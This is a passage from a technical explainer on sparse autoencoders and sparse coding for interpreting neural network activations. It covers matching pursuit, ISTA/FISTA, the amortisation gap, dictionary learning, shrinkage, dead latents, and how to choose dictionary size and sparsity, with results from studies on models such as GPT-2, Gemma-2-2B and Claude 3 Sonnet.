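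Probes that differ from the feature directions helped in the last section's two-feature example, but they can't help here because a probe for feature 1 that tilts away from feature 2 tilts towards feature 5. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) identifies two cases in which a one-pass encoder can match the optimal sparse code. Either the directions are orthogonal, or no two of them have a positive dot product and the encoder has its own weights. At most $2d$ directions can meet the second condition. The limit in a plane is therefore four, so the pentagon's five directions can't meet it.

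### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, reads one feature at a time. It starts with $z = 0$ and a residual $r = y$, then repeats three steps:

$$j = \arg\max_i \ a_i \cdot r, \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + a_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (a_j \cdot r)\, a_j .$$

Each step finds the direction that best matches what is still unexplained, credits that feature with the match, and subtracts its contribution. The first step selects feature 1 at value 1 when $y = a_1$, and at 0.3 when $y = 0.3a_1$. Both values are exact and leave a residual of zero. The neighbours are never selected, because their readings came entirely from feature 1.

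Two active neighbours are harder to recover. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, their first readings tie at 1.31. Suppose the algorithm selects feature 1. It assigns that feature the value 1.31, which includes 0.31 that belongs to feature 2, and then assigns feature 2 only 0.90. A third step would add feature 3, which is inactive, with a value of 0.28. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting the values of all the selected features by least squares after each selection. In this example it gets $(1, 1)$ after two steps.

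On some inputs, every method fails. If features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, then $y = 0.62a_2$, and the sparsest explanation is feature 2 alone.

### Iterative shrinkage

The other family of methods adjusts all the features at once. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, solves the Lasso by repeating

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda/2}\!\left(z^{(t)} + \eta A^\top (y - A z^{(t)})\right).$$

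The part inside the brackets is a step of gradient descent on the squared error. It takes the dot product of each direction with the residual and adds $\eta$ times the result to that direction's value. The function $S_\tau$ then sets values with magnitude below $\tau$ to zero and moves the rest towards zero by $\tau$. For features that cannot be negative, $S_\tau(x) = \max(0, x - \tau)$, which is a ReLU with a bias of $-\tau$. The algorithm converges if $\eta$ is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$.

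Starting from $z^{(0)} = 0$, the first step gives

$$z^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta A^\top y - \eta\lambda/2),$$

which is a one-pass encoder whose probes are the scaled feature directions. What the later steps add is the term $-\eta A^\top A z^{(t)}$, through which each active feature lowers the readings of the features that overlap with it.

For the pentagon the largest allowed step is $\eta = 0.4$. With $y = a_1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first step gives 0.38 for feature 1 and 0.10 for each neighbour. The neighbours rise to 0.18 by the fourth step and then fall, reaching zero after about twenty steps, while feature 1 approaches 0.95. A true value of 0.3 ends up at 0.25, and two active neighbours at value 1 end up at 0.96 each. Some shrinkage remains, but a least-squares refit of the selected features removes it. The threshold can be this low because the subtraction takes care of the interference,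 whereas the one-pass encoder needed a bias as large as the interference itself. (The ban on negative values matters for the pair of neighbours. Without it, feature 4 at $-1.62$ would explain the same $y$ with less total activity.)

FISTA, the fast version, takes the same step from a point slightly ahead of the current estimate:

$$q^{(t)} = z^{(t)} + \frac{s_t - 1}{s_{t+1}}\left(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad z^{(t+1)} = S_{\eta\lambda/2}\!\left(q^{(t)} + \eta A^\top (y - A q^{(t)})\right),$$

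with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_{t+1} = \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + 4s_t^2}\right)$. After $t$ steps, its objective is within order $1/t^2$ of the minimum, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of FISTA steps at 100 to 300. Each step multiplies by $A$ and by $A^\top$, which takes about as much computation as running an SAE once. Matching pursuit needs only about $k$ steps, but it has to take them in sequence. It also never drops a feature it selected by mistake, whereas FISTA can switch a feature on and later switch it off.

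LISTA, a compromise from 2010, unrolls a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network and trains the matrices and thresholds instead of computing them from $A$. It can match FISTA in 10 to 20 layers. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) describes a variant that computes the matrix analytically and trains only a step size and a threshold for each layer.

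### What one pass cannot do

The difference between an encoder's codes and the best sparse codes is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder always has this gap. Their theorem assumes no noise, that $m > d$, and that any combination of up to $k$ features can occur, with $k \ge 2$. It also assumes that $A$ has the restricted isometry property and that $d$ is at least $k \log(m/k)$, so that an optimal method would succeed.

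The proof is short for a ReLU and features that are never negative. Let $C = BA$, as in the last section, so that the readings before the ReLU are $Cz$, and suppose the encoder is always right. When only feature $j$ is active, at value 1, its reading must be 1, so $C_{jj} = 1$. If another feature $i$ is also active at value 1, its reading is $C_{ii} + C_{ij} = 1 + C_{ij}$, which must equal 1, so $C_{ij} = 0$. This holds for every pair, so $C$ is the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $C$ maps through $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, which is a contradiction when $m > d$. Adding a bias doesn't change this result.

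The theorem shows that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse input exactly. That is a strict standard, and the theorem doesn't give how far short of it the encoder falls. Garg and colleagues showed that a one-pass readout can get arbitrarily close if the layer is wide enough. O'Neill and colleagues also discuss earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder finds the right features with high probability if the inputs are random and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. These results are compatible with the theorem for the same reason that the $k$ and $k^2$ bounds of the last section are compatible with each other.

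*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to noisy activations. In its model, each feature is on or off independently, and the readout should return the probability that feature $i$ is on. If $a_i$ is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other direction, no function of a single projection $b_i \cdot y$ can return that probability for every $y$.

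They explain why with the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn is just as wet as before. How strongly the wet lawn points to the sprinkler therefore depends on the roof, but a fixed projection gives the lawn and the roof the same weights every time. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. It does not cover TopK, which keeps or discards each reading depending on all the others. The readings that TopK keeps still include interference, like the two values of 1.31 in the pentagon.

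### Larger encoders

To see how much the gap matters in practice, O'Neill and colleagues compared four ways of computing the codes: an ordinary SAE encoder; a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with at least one extra hidden layer; sparse coding, which optimises the codes for each input; and a hybrid that optimises the codes using an SAE's dictionary. The synthetic data had $m = 16$, $d = 8$ and $k = 3$. They scored the codes by matching each learned coordinate to a true feature and averaging the absolute correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

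With encoders trained on the true codes, the largest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The MLPs' lead grew slightly in a larger version of this test, with $m = 1{,}000$, $d = 200$ and $k = 20$. When the true dictionary was fixed and the codes were hidden, the MLPs scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the codes for each input scored highest. When both the dictionary and the codes were hidden, sparse coding scored more than 10 per cent higher than the other three methods.

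They then trained three methods on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a width of 768, using 406 million tokens. Each method learned 16,896 directions. Nobody knows GPT-2's true features, so the researchers measured how easy the learned ones were to explain. The language model GPT-4o described 500 features per method, and a second copy used each description to predict which passages would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse coding method.

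So the MLP did better on a real model, but the method closest to optimal inference did not. O'Neill and colleagues blame poor tuning for the iterative method's result and have no explanation for the MLP's large lead. Also, the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe.

One objection to richer encoders is that they might extract features the network itself cannot read. O'Neill and colleagues reply that an activation vector results from many layers of computation, so a single linear map seems too strict a limit. Vompa adds that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can provably carry out LISTA-like algorithms over several layers. We don't know whether trained models do this, but if they do, they could be using features that a one-pass encoder misses.

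### Encoders that iterate

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the MP-SAE, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps and trains the dictionary through them. They were mainly interested in hierarchies, such as a general feature with more specific ones beneath it. In a synthetic test with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK applies TopK across a whole batch of inputs) tended to merge the children's directions with their parent's. An SAE designed for hierarchies kept the levels apart but distorted the overlaps between siblings. The MP-SAE kept the levels apart and represented the overlaps correctly, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much.

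On four image networks, the MP-SAE also reconstructed the activations better than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Extra steps at test time only lowered its error, whereas a TopK SAE's error could rise if $K$ differed from its training value. Costa and colleagues say they don't mean to present the MP-SAE as a superior design, and that it may be poorly suited to data without a hierarchy.

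Better reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested MP-SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark in which the true features are known. They increased the overlap between the features by lowering the width of the activations from 1,536 to 256. The MP-SAEs then reconstructed the activations better but recovered fewer of the true features, while every other type of SAE reconstructed the activations less well. A flexible encoder can apparently use the overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong directions.

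Vompa built an encoder on iterative hard thresholding, which resembles ISTA but keeps the $K$ largest values instead of subtracting a threshold. The IHT-SAE starts from the output $z^{(0)}$ of an ordinary TopK encoder and refines it:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(z^{(t)} + \eta_t A^\top (y - A z^{(t)})\right)\right),$$

where $A$ is now the SAE's own dictionary and training sets the step sizes $\eta_t$. Matching pursuit adds at most one feature per step, so it needs about as many steps as there are active features. The IHT-SAE can adjust many features at once, and the number of steps is a separate choice.

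Vompa tested both on CLIP, an image network, and on Qwen3-4B, a language model, with at most 32 active latents. The comparison includes the share of variance that the reconstruction explains and how much the network's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
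| IHT, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative encoders reduced the damage by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit reduced it by more than half, but 16 steps of IHT increased it, even though all the encoders explained about 0.999 of the variance. Vompa attributes this difference to a few values in the language model that are far larger than the rest, which matching pursuit subtracts before they can distort the smaller ones.

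### New combinations of familiar features

Each of these iterative encoders learned its own dictionary during training, so it's hard to say whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the difference in results. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two effects, using inputs on which a trained encoder was likely to fail.

They drew $A$ at random and gave the active features values between 0 and 1. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data, so the test combinations were new even though each feature had appeared in training. The task was to compute the codes and then use a simple classifier on them to predict whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. An encoder can do well in training by detecting the features that usually occur with feature 1, but this shortcut fails on the test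 data.

FISTA with the true dictionary has no training data to overfit, and it stayed near-perfect at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, with about 97 per cent accuracy on the new combinations. Recovery began abruptly once $d$ exceeded about $2k\log(m/k)$, so the constant, which the last section set to one, is about two for these random matrices. If that carries over to a million features with 100 active, sparse optimisation needs about 1,840 dimensions, well below 4,096. By the same estimate, the eight dimensions in the small experiments of O'Neill and colleagues were probably slightly too few for reliable recovery, while the 200 in their larger test were enough.

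The next method, DL-FISTA, also had to learn the dictionary, which it did by alternating between running FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 per cent accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the raw activations. At 10,000 features, its codes had a correlation score of only about 0.3, but the score was about as low on familiar combinations as on new ones. The SAEs' codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

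More data didn't help the SAEs much either. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

To test whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The score mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, as before, whereas it should have risen sharply if the encoder had been the main problem. DL-FISTA scored between 0.75 and 0.95 in the same comparison at moderate sizes. With 5,000 features and the best choice of $\lambda$, the swap raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the result with the true dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own codes made no difference once it had run for 100 steps,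 as one would expect, since the Lasso is convex.

The error came mainly from the learned directions. At 5,000 features, the cosine between a learned direction and its closest match in the true dictionary was only about 0.2 to 0.35. The column lengths were right, and correcting them further changed nothing. DL-FISTA did no better at this size, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. The codes were also poor. With 10 features truly active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which around one in a hundred was correct. TopK activated about 10, nearly all of them wrong.

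TopK was an exception when there were few features. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes scored about 0.87 on new combinations, close to DL-FISTA. This advantage disappeared as the number of features grew. The general conclusion against SAEs is therefore best supported for large dictionaries and for the ReLU and JumpReLU types.

A separate toy experiment is relevant to the MLP encoders of O'Neill and colleagues. It had three features in two dimensions, and the training data included every pair except features 1 and 3. With an extra hidden layer in its encoder, the SAE produced nearly perfect codes for the training pairs, but it got the new pair completely wrong because it assigned every input to one of the training pairs. A larger encoder can therefore close the amortisation gap on familiar data and still fail on a new combination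 of features, which FISTA with a correct dictionary would handle like any other.

### Gains on language models

Nobody knows the true dictionary for a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test DL-FISTA with directions the method had learned itself. They trained classifiers on its codes for eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the average accuracy was 92.38 per cent, compared with 92.21 for both SAE codes and raw activations. The difference is about as large as the errors they report.

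On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 learned directions, DL-FISTA averaged 95.79 per cent, a TopK SAE 94.63 and the raw activations 95.62. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, though its lead was small, and beat the raw activations on six, with an average lead of less than 0.2 points. These datasets don't withhold any combinations of features, so they don't test the situation in which SAEs failed worst on synthetic data.

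Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. It takes ten steps to compute the probability that each feature is on, and overlapping features suppress one another during these steps. Its learning rule compensates for how rarely some features occur. A classifier using only one of BeFOND's 524,288 latents reached 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data. In a test of whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best of these SAEs scored 0.748.

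They also trained a more conventional iterative method, which took twenty steps per input but updated its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It scored 75.1 per cent and 0.685, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests.

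## Learning the directions from activations

In tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the SAEs' errors came mainly from badly learned directions. For a real network, we can learn the directions only from a large collection of activation vectors $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$.

The unknowns are now a dictionary $\hat A$ with $M$ columns $\hat a_i$, and a sparse code $\hat z^{(n)}$ for each vector. (Hats mark estimates. The researcher picks $M$, which may differ from the true number of features $m$.) The usual objective is the Lasso's, summed over all the vectors, with the dictionary as an extra unknown:

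$$\min_{\hat A,\ \hat z^{(1)},\dots,\hat z^{(N)}} \ \sum_{n=1}^N \left( \|y^{(n)} - \hat A \hat z^{(n)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\hat z^{(n)}\|_1 \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat a_i\|_2 \le 1 .$$

Without the limit on column length, very long columns with tiny codes would give the same reconstruction and make the penalty all but vanish.

### Alternating between codes and directions

The objective isn't convex in the dictionary and the codes together, but it is convex in either one if the other stays fixed. The classic method, which Olshausen and Field used and DL-FISTA follows, therefore alternates between the two. With the dictionary fixed, FISTA can compute the codes. With the codes fixed, the dictionary is a least-squares problem, and a gradient step on one vector is

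$$\hat A \leftarrow \hat A + \eta\,(y - \hat A \hat z)\,\hat z^\top ,$$

followed by rescaling the columns. Each direction moves towards the residual in proportion to its own coefficient, so inactive directions stay where they are.

Suppose the only active feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value 5, so that $y = (3, 4)$, and the closest guess in the dictionary is $(0, 1)$. If we ignore the penalty, the guess gets a coefficient of 4 and leaves a residual of $(3, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the step moves the guess to $(0.6, 1)$, or $(0.51, 0.86)$ after rescaling. Its cosine with the true direction rises from 0.8 to 0.99.

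In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to BERT, a 12-layer language model with a width of 768. They fitted a single dictionary to the activations of all the layers. For each batch of 200 vectors, they ran 1,000 FISTA steps and then updated the dictionary once. They gave rare words more weight so that common words such as "the" and "a" would not dominate.

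One of the learned directions responded to "left" used as a verb. At the bottom of the network, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 4, a classifier using only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent, about the same as the 96.3 per cent achieved by a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Other directions responded to patterns nobody had thought to look for, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets.

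Training on 40 million vectors, in 200,000 batches, took about two days on one graphics card. At that rate, training on the 8 billion vectors used in a 2023 study would have taken more than a year.

### Sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classic methods before settling on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle very large datasets. They also worried, as others did about richer encoders, that a stronger method might find features the network itself can't extract.

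An SAE replaces the separate Lasso problems with a one-pass encoder, and gradient descent trains it together with the dictionary:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(B(y - b) + t\big), \qquad \hat y = \hat A \hat z + b .$$

The offset $b$ starts out at a typical activation vector, so the latents only have to explain how $y$ differs from it. The loss for one vector is

$$\|y - \hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\hat z\|_1 ,$$

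with every column of $\hat A$ kept at length 1. This is the dictionary-learning objective again, except that the codes are no longer free. They are whatever the encoder outputs, so $N$ separate problems become a single set of weights, $B$, $t$, $\hat A$ and $b$, which training adjusts one batch at a time.

According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), researchers had already trained SAEs directly on images in 2011 and 2014 and found features such as edges. It was less clear that SAEs would find the right directions in a network's activations, since a dictionary can reconstruct its data well and still contain the wrong directions.

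The AI safety company Conjecture tested this on synthetic data in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The data had twice as many features as dimensions, in random directions. Some features were more common than others, and their activity was correlated. To score a dictionary, the researchers found the closest learned direction to each true one and averaged the cosines:

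$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max_j \ \cos(a_i, \hat a_j) .$$

The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, somewhat to the researchers' surprise. It did so over a range of penalties $\lambda$ spanning almost a factor of ten. Below that range, it still reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions.

The same method gave unclear results on a small language model, and the report's author later suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The report also mentioned weak evidence for more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. The author came to regret publishing that figure because many readers took it more seriously than its caveats.

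### The first dictionaries for language models

Two groups got clearer results in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have widths of 512 and 1,024. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents as dimensions. As in the later GPT-2 test of O'Neill and colleagues, a language model described each latent and then predicted its activity from the description. The score here was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

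On average the latents scored well above neurons, random directions and principal components. In the early layers they also beat independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, but this lead had disappeared by layer 4. In the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The first five latents in one dictionary scored only between −0.11 and 0.57. Individual cases were more persuasive. For example, one latent responded to apostrophes, and subtracting its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

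Bricken and colleagues used a much simpler network, a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One latent in that dictionary responded to Arabic script, and no single neuron was equivalent to it. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic text.

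*Towards Monosemanticity* chose Arabic script as an example because it is easy to check automatically. For a fairer sample, one author scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The scores went up to 14 and covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron responded to.

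Replacing the layer's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions. The figure reached 94.5 per cent with 131,072 latents. Bricken and colleagues warn that such percentages may be misleading, since the remainder could consist of a very large number of rare features.

Cunningham and colleagues set the encoder to $B = \hat A^\top$, so that each latent's probe is its dictionary direction. Bricken and colleagues instead trained the encoder and dictionary separately. They found that when latents had similar directions, their probes tilted away from one another, which reduced the interference. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's probe and its direction. This difference fits the theory of Garg and colleagues, in which reading a feature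 and representing it are separate tasks.

### Shrinkage

Both groups used the L1 penalty, and with it they inherited the Lasso's shrinkage. Suppose a latent's direction is perpendicular to those of the other active latents and has dot product $x$ with the activation vector. The value that minimises $(x - \hat z)^2 + \lambda \hat z$ is then the soft threshold that ISTA also uses,

$$\hat z = \max(0,\ x - \lambda/2) .$$

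With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 2 becomes 1.5, and a true value of 20 becomes 19.5, even though 20 is too large to be mistaken for noise. More data doesn't remove this bias, because 1.5 is the minimum of the loss when the true value is 2. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the bias but makes more latents active, because $\lambda$ controls both which latents are active and how far their values shrink.

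A least-squares refit removed this bias in the pentagon example. The later SAE designs likewise separate choosing a latent from estimating its size.

| Encoder | When a latent is active | What keeps the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its reading is above zero | L1 penalty on the values |
| Gated | a separate on/off reading is above zero | L1 penalty on the on/off readings only |
| JumpReLU | its reading exceeds its own threshold | penalty that roughly counts active latents |
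| TopK | its reading is among the $K$ largest for this input | the choice of $K$ |
| BatchTopK | its reading is among the $bK$ largest in a batch of $b$ inputs | the choice of $K$, as an average |

TopK is the simplest way to avoid shrinkage because it needs no penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses it explicitly for that purpose.

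JumpReLU is harder to train. A slight change in a threshold usually leaves the output exactly the same, so the gradient for the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore substitutes an artificial gradient whenever a reading falls in a narrow band around the threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) follows a recipe in which the penalty on a latent with a unit-length direction is $\tanh(4\hat z_i)$. This penalty is about 0.38 for a value of 0.1 and practically 1 for values of 2 and 20, so it does almost nothing to shrink large values.

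### Latents that never activate

A ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the ordinary loss never changes its weights, so the latent stays dead for the rest of training and the dictionary has fewer usable latents than its size suggests.

At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues restarted every latent that had not activated for 12,500 steps by pointing it toward an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. They gave the new probe a small length so that the latent would respond only weakly at first. This helped, although the loss jumped after each restart.

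*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, uses an extra loss term instead. The SAE's error on each input becomes a second target, and only dead latents may try to reconstruct it:

$$\|e - \hat e\|_2^2, \qquad e = y - \hat y .$$

Here $\hat e$ is the reconstruction from the dead latents with the largest readings. A latent counts as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The term gives the selected latents a gradient and trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss. It left almost no latents dead.

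Latents that do fire can still be uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each fired on roughly one token in 10 million, and almost none of them were interpretable. In Nanda's replication, more than half the latents belonged to such a cluster, and nearly all of these had the same probe. Bricken and colleagues think the cluster is a by-product of SAE training rather than a property of the network.

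### From thousands of latents to millions

With these changes, researchers trained SAEs on the large commercial models of 2024. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also compared encoders with 128 active latents and found that TopK damaged GPT-4's predictions less than the alternatives did at the same reconstruction error, though they were less sure of this than of the same result on GPT-2.

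In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and others at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though about two thirds of the latents in the largest were dead. Their best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they held this latent at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence for one latent, but we can infer little from it about the millions that nobody has examined.

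Researchers have since proposed many more designs, but agreement about them has not kept up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies. Some newer encoders vary the number of active latents with the complexity of the input, and others try to cover both common and rare features. Other methods change the training data so that rare concepts appear more often, or organise the latents into levels from general to specific.

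The survey doesn't identify a best design, perhaps because its comparisons don't consistently favor one. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its effect on the model's predictions is mixed when compared with JumpReLU. A dictionary can fail because the features don't fit the assumed form, because too few or too many latents are active, because the data lack examples, or because the encoder computes poor codes. A better encoder fixes only the last of these problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend finding the cause before changing the design, and judging feature recovery separately from reconstruction.

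### Choosing the number of latents

No formula gives the dictionary size $M$. In Conjecture's synthetic tests, a dictionary too small for the data learned mixtures of features, while one up to eight times too large still recovered almost all of them. The extra latents were mostly dead or duplicates of others. Conjecture therefore suggested choosing a dictionary that is too large rather than too small.

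They also proposed three signs that a dictionary is large enough, for use when the true features are unknown. Dead latents should start to appear, the loss should stay flat over a range of penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes should learn the same directions, because dictionaries that miss the true features are unlikely to miss them in the same way. All three signs worked on the synthetic data. On the language model, no latents died even in the largest dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes learned rather different directions.

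Bricken and colleagues doubt that the exact number of latents matters much. Larger dictionaries kept splitting broad latents into narrower ones, so they see a small dictionary as a summary of a large one. The practical limit is then the resources needed for training. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron has a million latents and about 20 billion parameters. Many of its latents would activate so rarely that training might need a substantial share of the data used for the original model.

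### Choosing how many are active

Raising $K$, or lowering the $\lambda$ that determines it indirectly, allows more active latents, which reduces the reconstruction error but makes each code harder to read. Researchers usually plot error against sparsity and prefer the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can favour the wrong dictionary.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, each with the value 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40 per cent, and the rest have neither. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. With the correct directions, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but loses feature 2 whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the first latent instead points along a mixture of 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.4 of feature 2, the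 error is 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are active, which lowers the average to 0.154.

If the second latent can also move, the error falls to zero. One latent points along feature 1, and the other points halfway between the two features to represent the pair. This dictionary has the lowest possible training loss, but it has no latent for feature 2.

The same pressure exists in larger dictionaries. Suppose latent $i$ tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards a feature $j$. On inputs where $j$ is active but left out of the top $K$, the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon z_i z_j$, while on all other inputs it rises only by order $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the decrease outweighs the increase, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

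Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents. The latents for four of the features picked up a component of the fifth, which was positive when the fifth tended to occur with the others and negative when it tended to occur without them. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

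Their proof doesn't explain the negative components, because it covers an SAE without biases, where only positive tilts help. The offset $b$ probably causes them. It can supply an average amount of each missing feature, which is too much on inputs where that feature is rarer than usual.

With 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents reached a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so anyone comparing the two on the usual plot of error against sparsity would have rejected the correct one. Every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture of features. When 18 active latents were allowed, some latents were still mixtures, but many were correct. Training recovered the true features when the limit started too high and was lowered to 11, but not when it started too low and was raised.

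Setting the limit too high can still greatly reduce the number of features an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of the features at $K = 20$ but only 23.4 per cent at $K = 50$.

The right sparsity also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the best average number of active latents was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active at once on average. The other 25 features have no latent, so they shouldn't count toward the target sparsity.

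Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a good number of active latents, without knowing the true features, by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary columns. Latents that have absorbed the same extra feature point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the synthetic tests, the average was lowest at the true number. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, it rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that used only a few latents also did best at around 200. Most publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so this evidence suggests that their latents are probably mixtures of features.

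The figure of 200 is rough, because the curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range above it. There may be no single right value. At 750 active latents, some seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, as if the limit were too low for the first group and too high for the second. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, performed better than BatchTopK at such high values.

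If around 200 features are active at once, choosing $K$ correctly won't be enough for a one-pass encoder. For 32,768 features in random directions, a threshold would need about 12,200 dimensions to reliably separate all the active features from the inactive ones, according to the formula of Li and colleagues. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304. Sparse optimisation would need only about 2,000, according to the rule that fitted the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. These figures are rough because real feature directions are not random, but they suggest that a one-pass SAE would misread some latents on a typical input even with a correct dictionary.

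## When the data determine the directions

More training helps an SAE only if there is a single right answer to find. It therefore matters whether an activation vector has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and whether only one dictionary gives sparse codes for a given collection of activation vectors.

### One code for each activation vector

As the first section showed, a $k$-sparse code is unique if every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent. The condition is also necessary. If some set of $2k$ columns is dependent, there are coefficients, not all zero, with

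$$c_1 a_1 + \dots + c_{2k}\, a_{2k} = 0 ,$$

and moving half of the terms to the other side gives

$$c_1 a_1 + \dots + c_k a_k = -c_{k+1}\, a_{k+1} - \dots - c_{2k}\, a_{2k} .$$

Both sides equal the same activation vector, but they use different features.

The spark of $A$ is the size of its smallest dependent set of columns,

$$\operatorname{spark}(A) = \min\{\|n\|_0 : An = 0,\ n \neq 0\} ,$$

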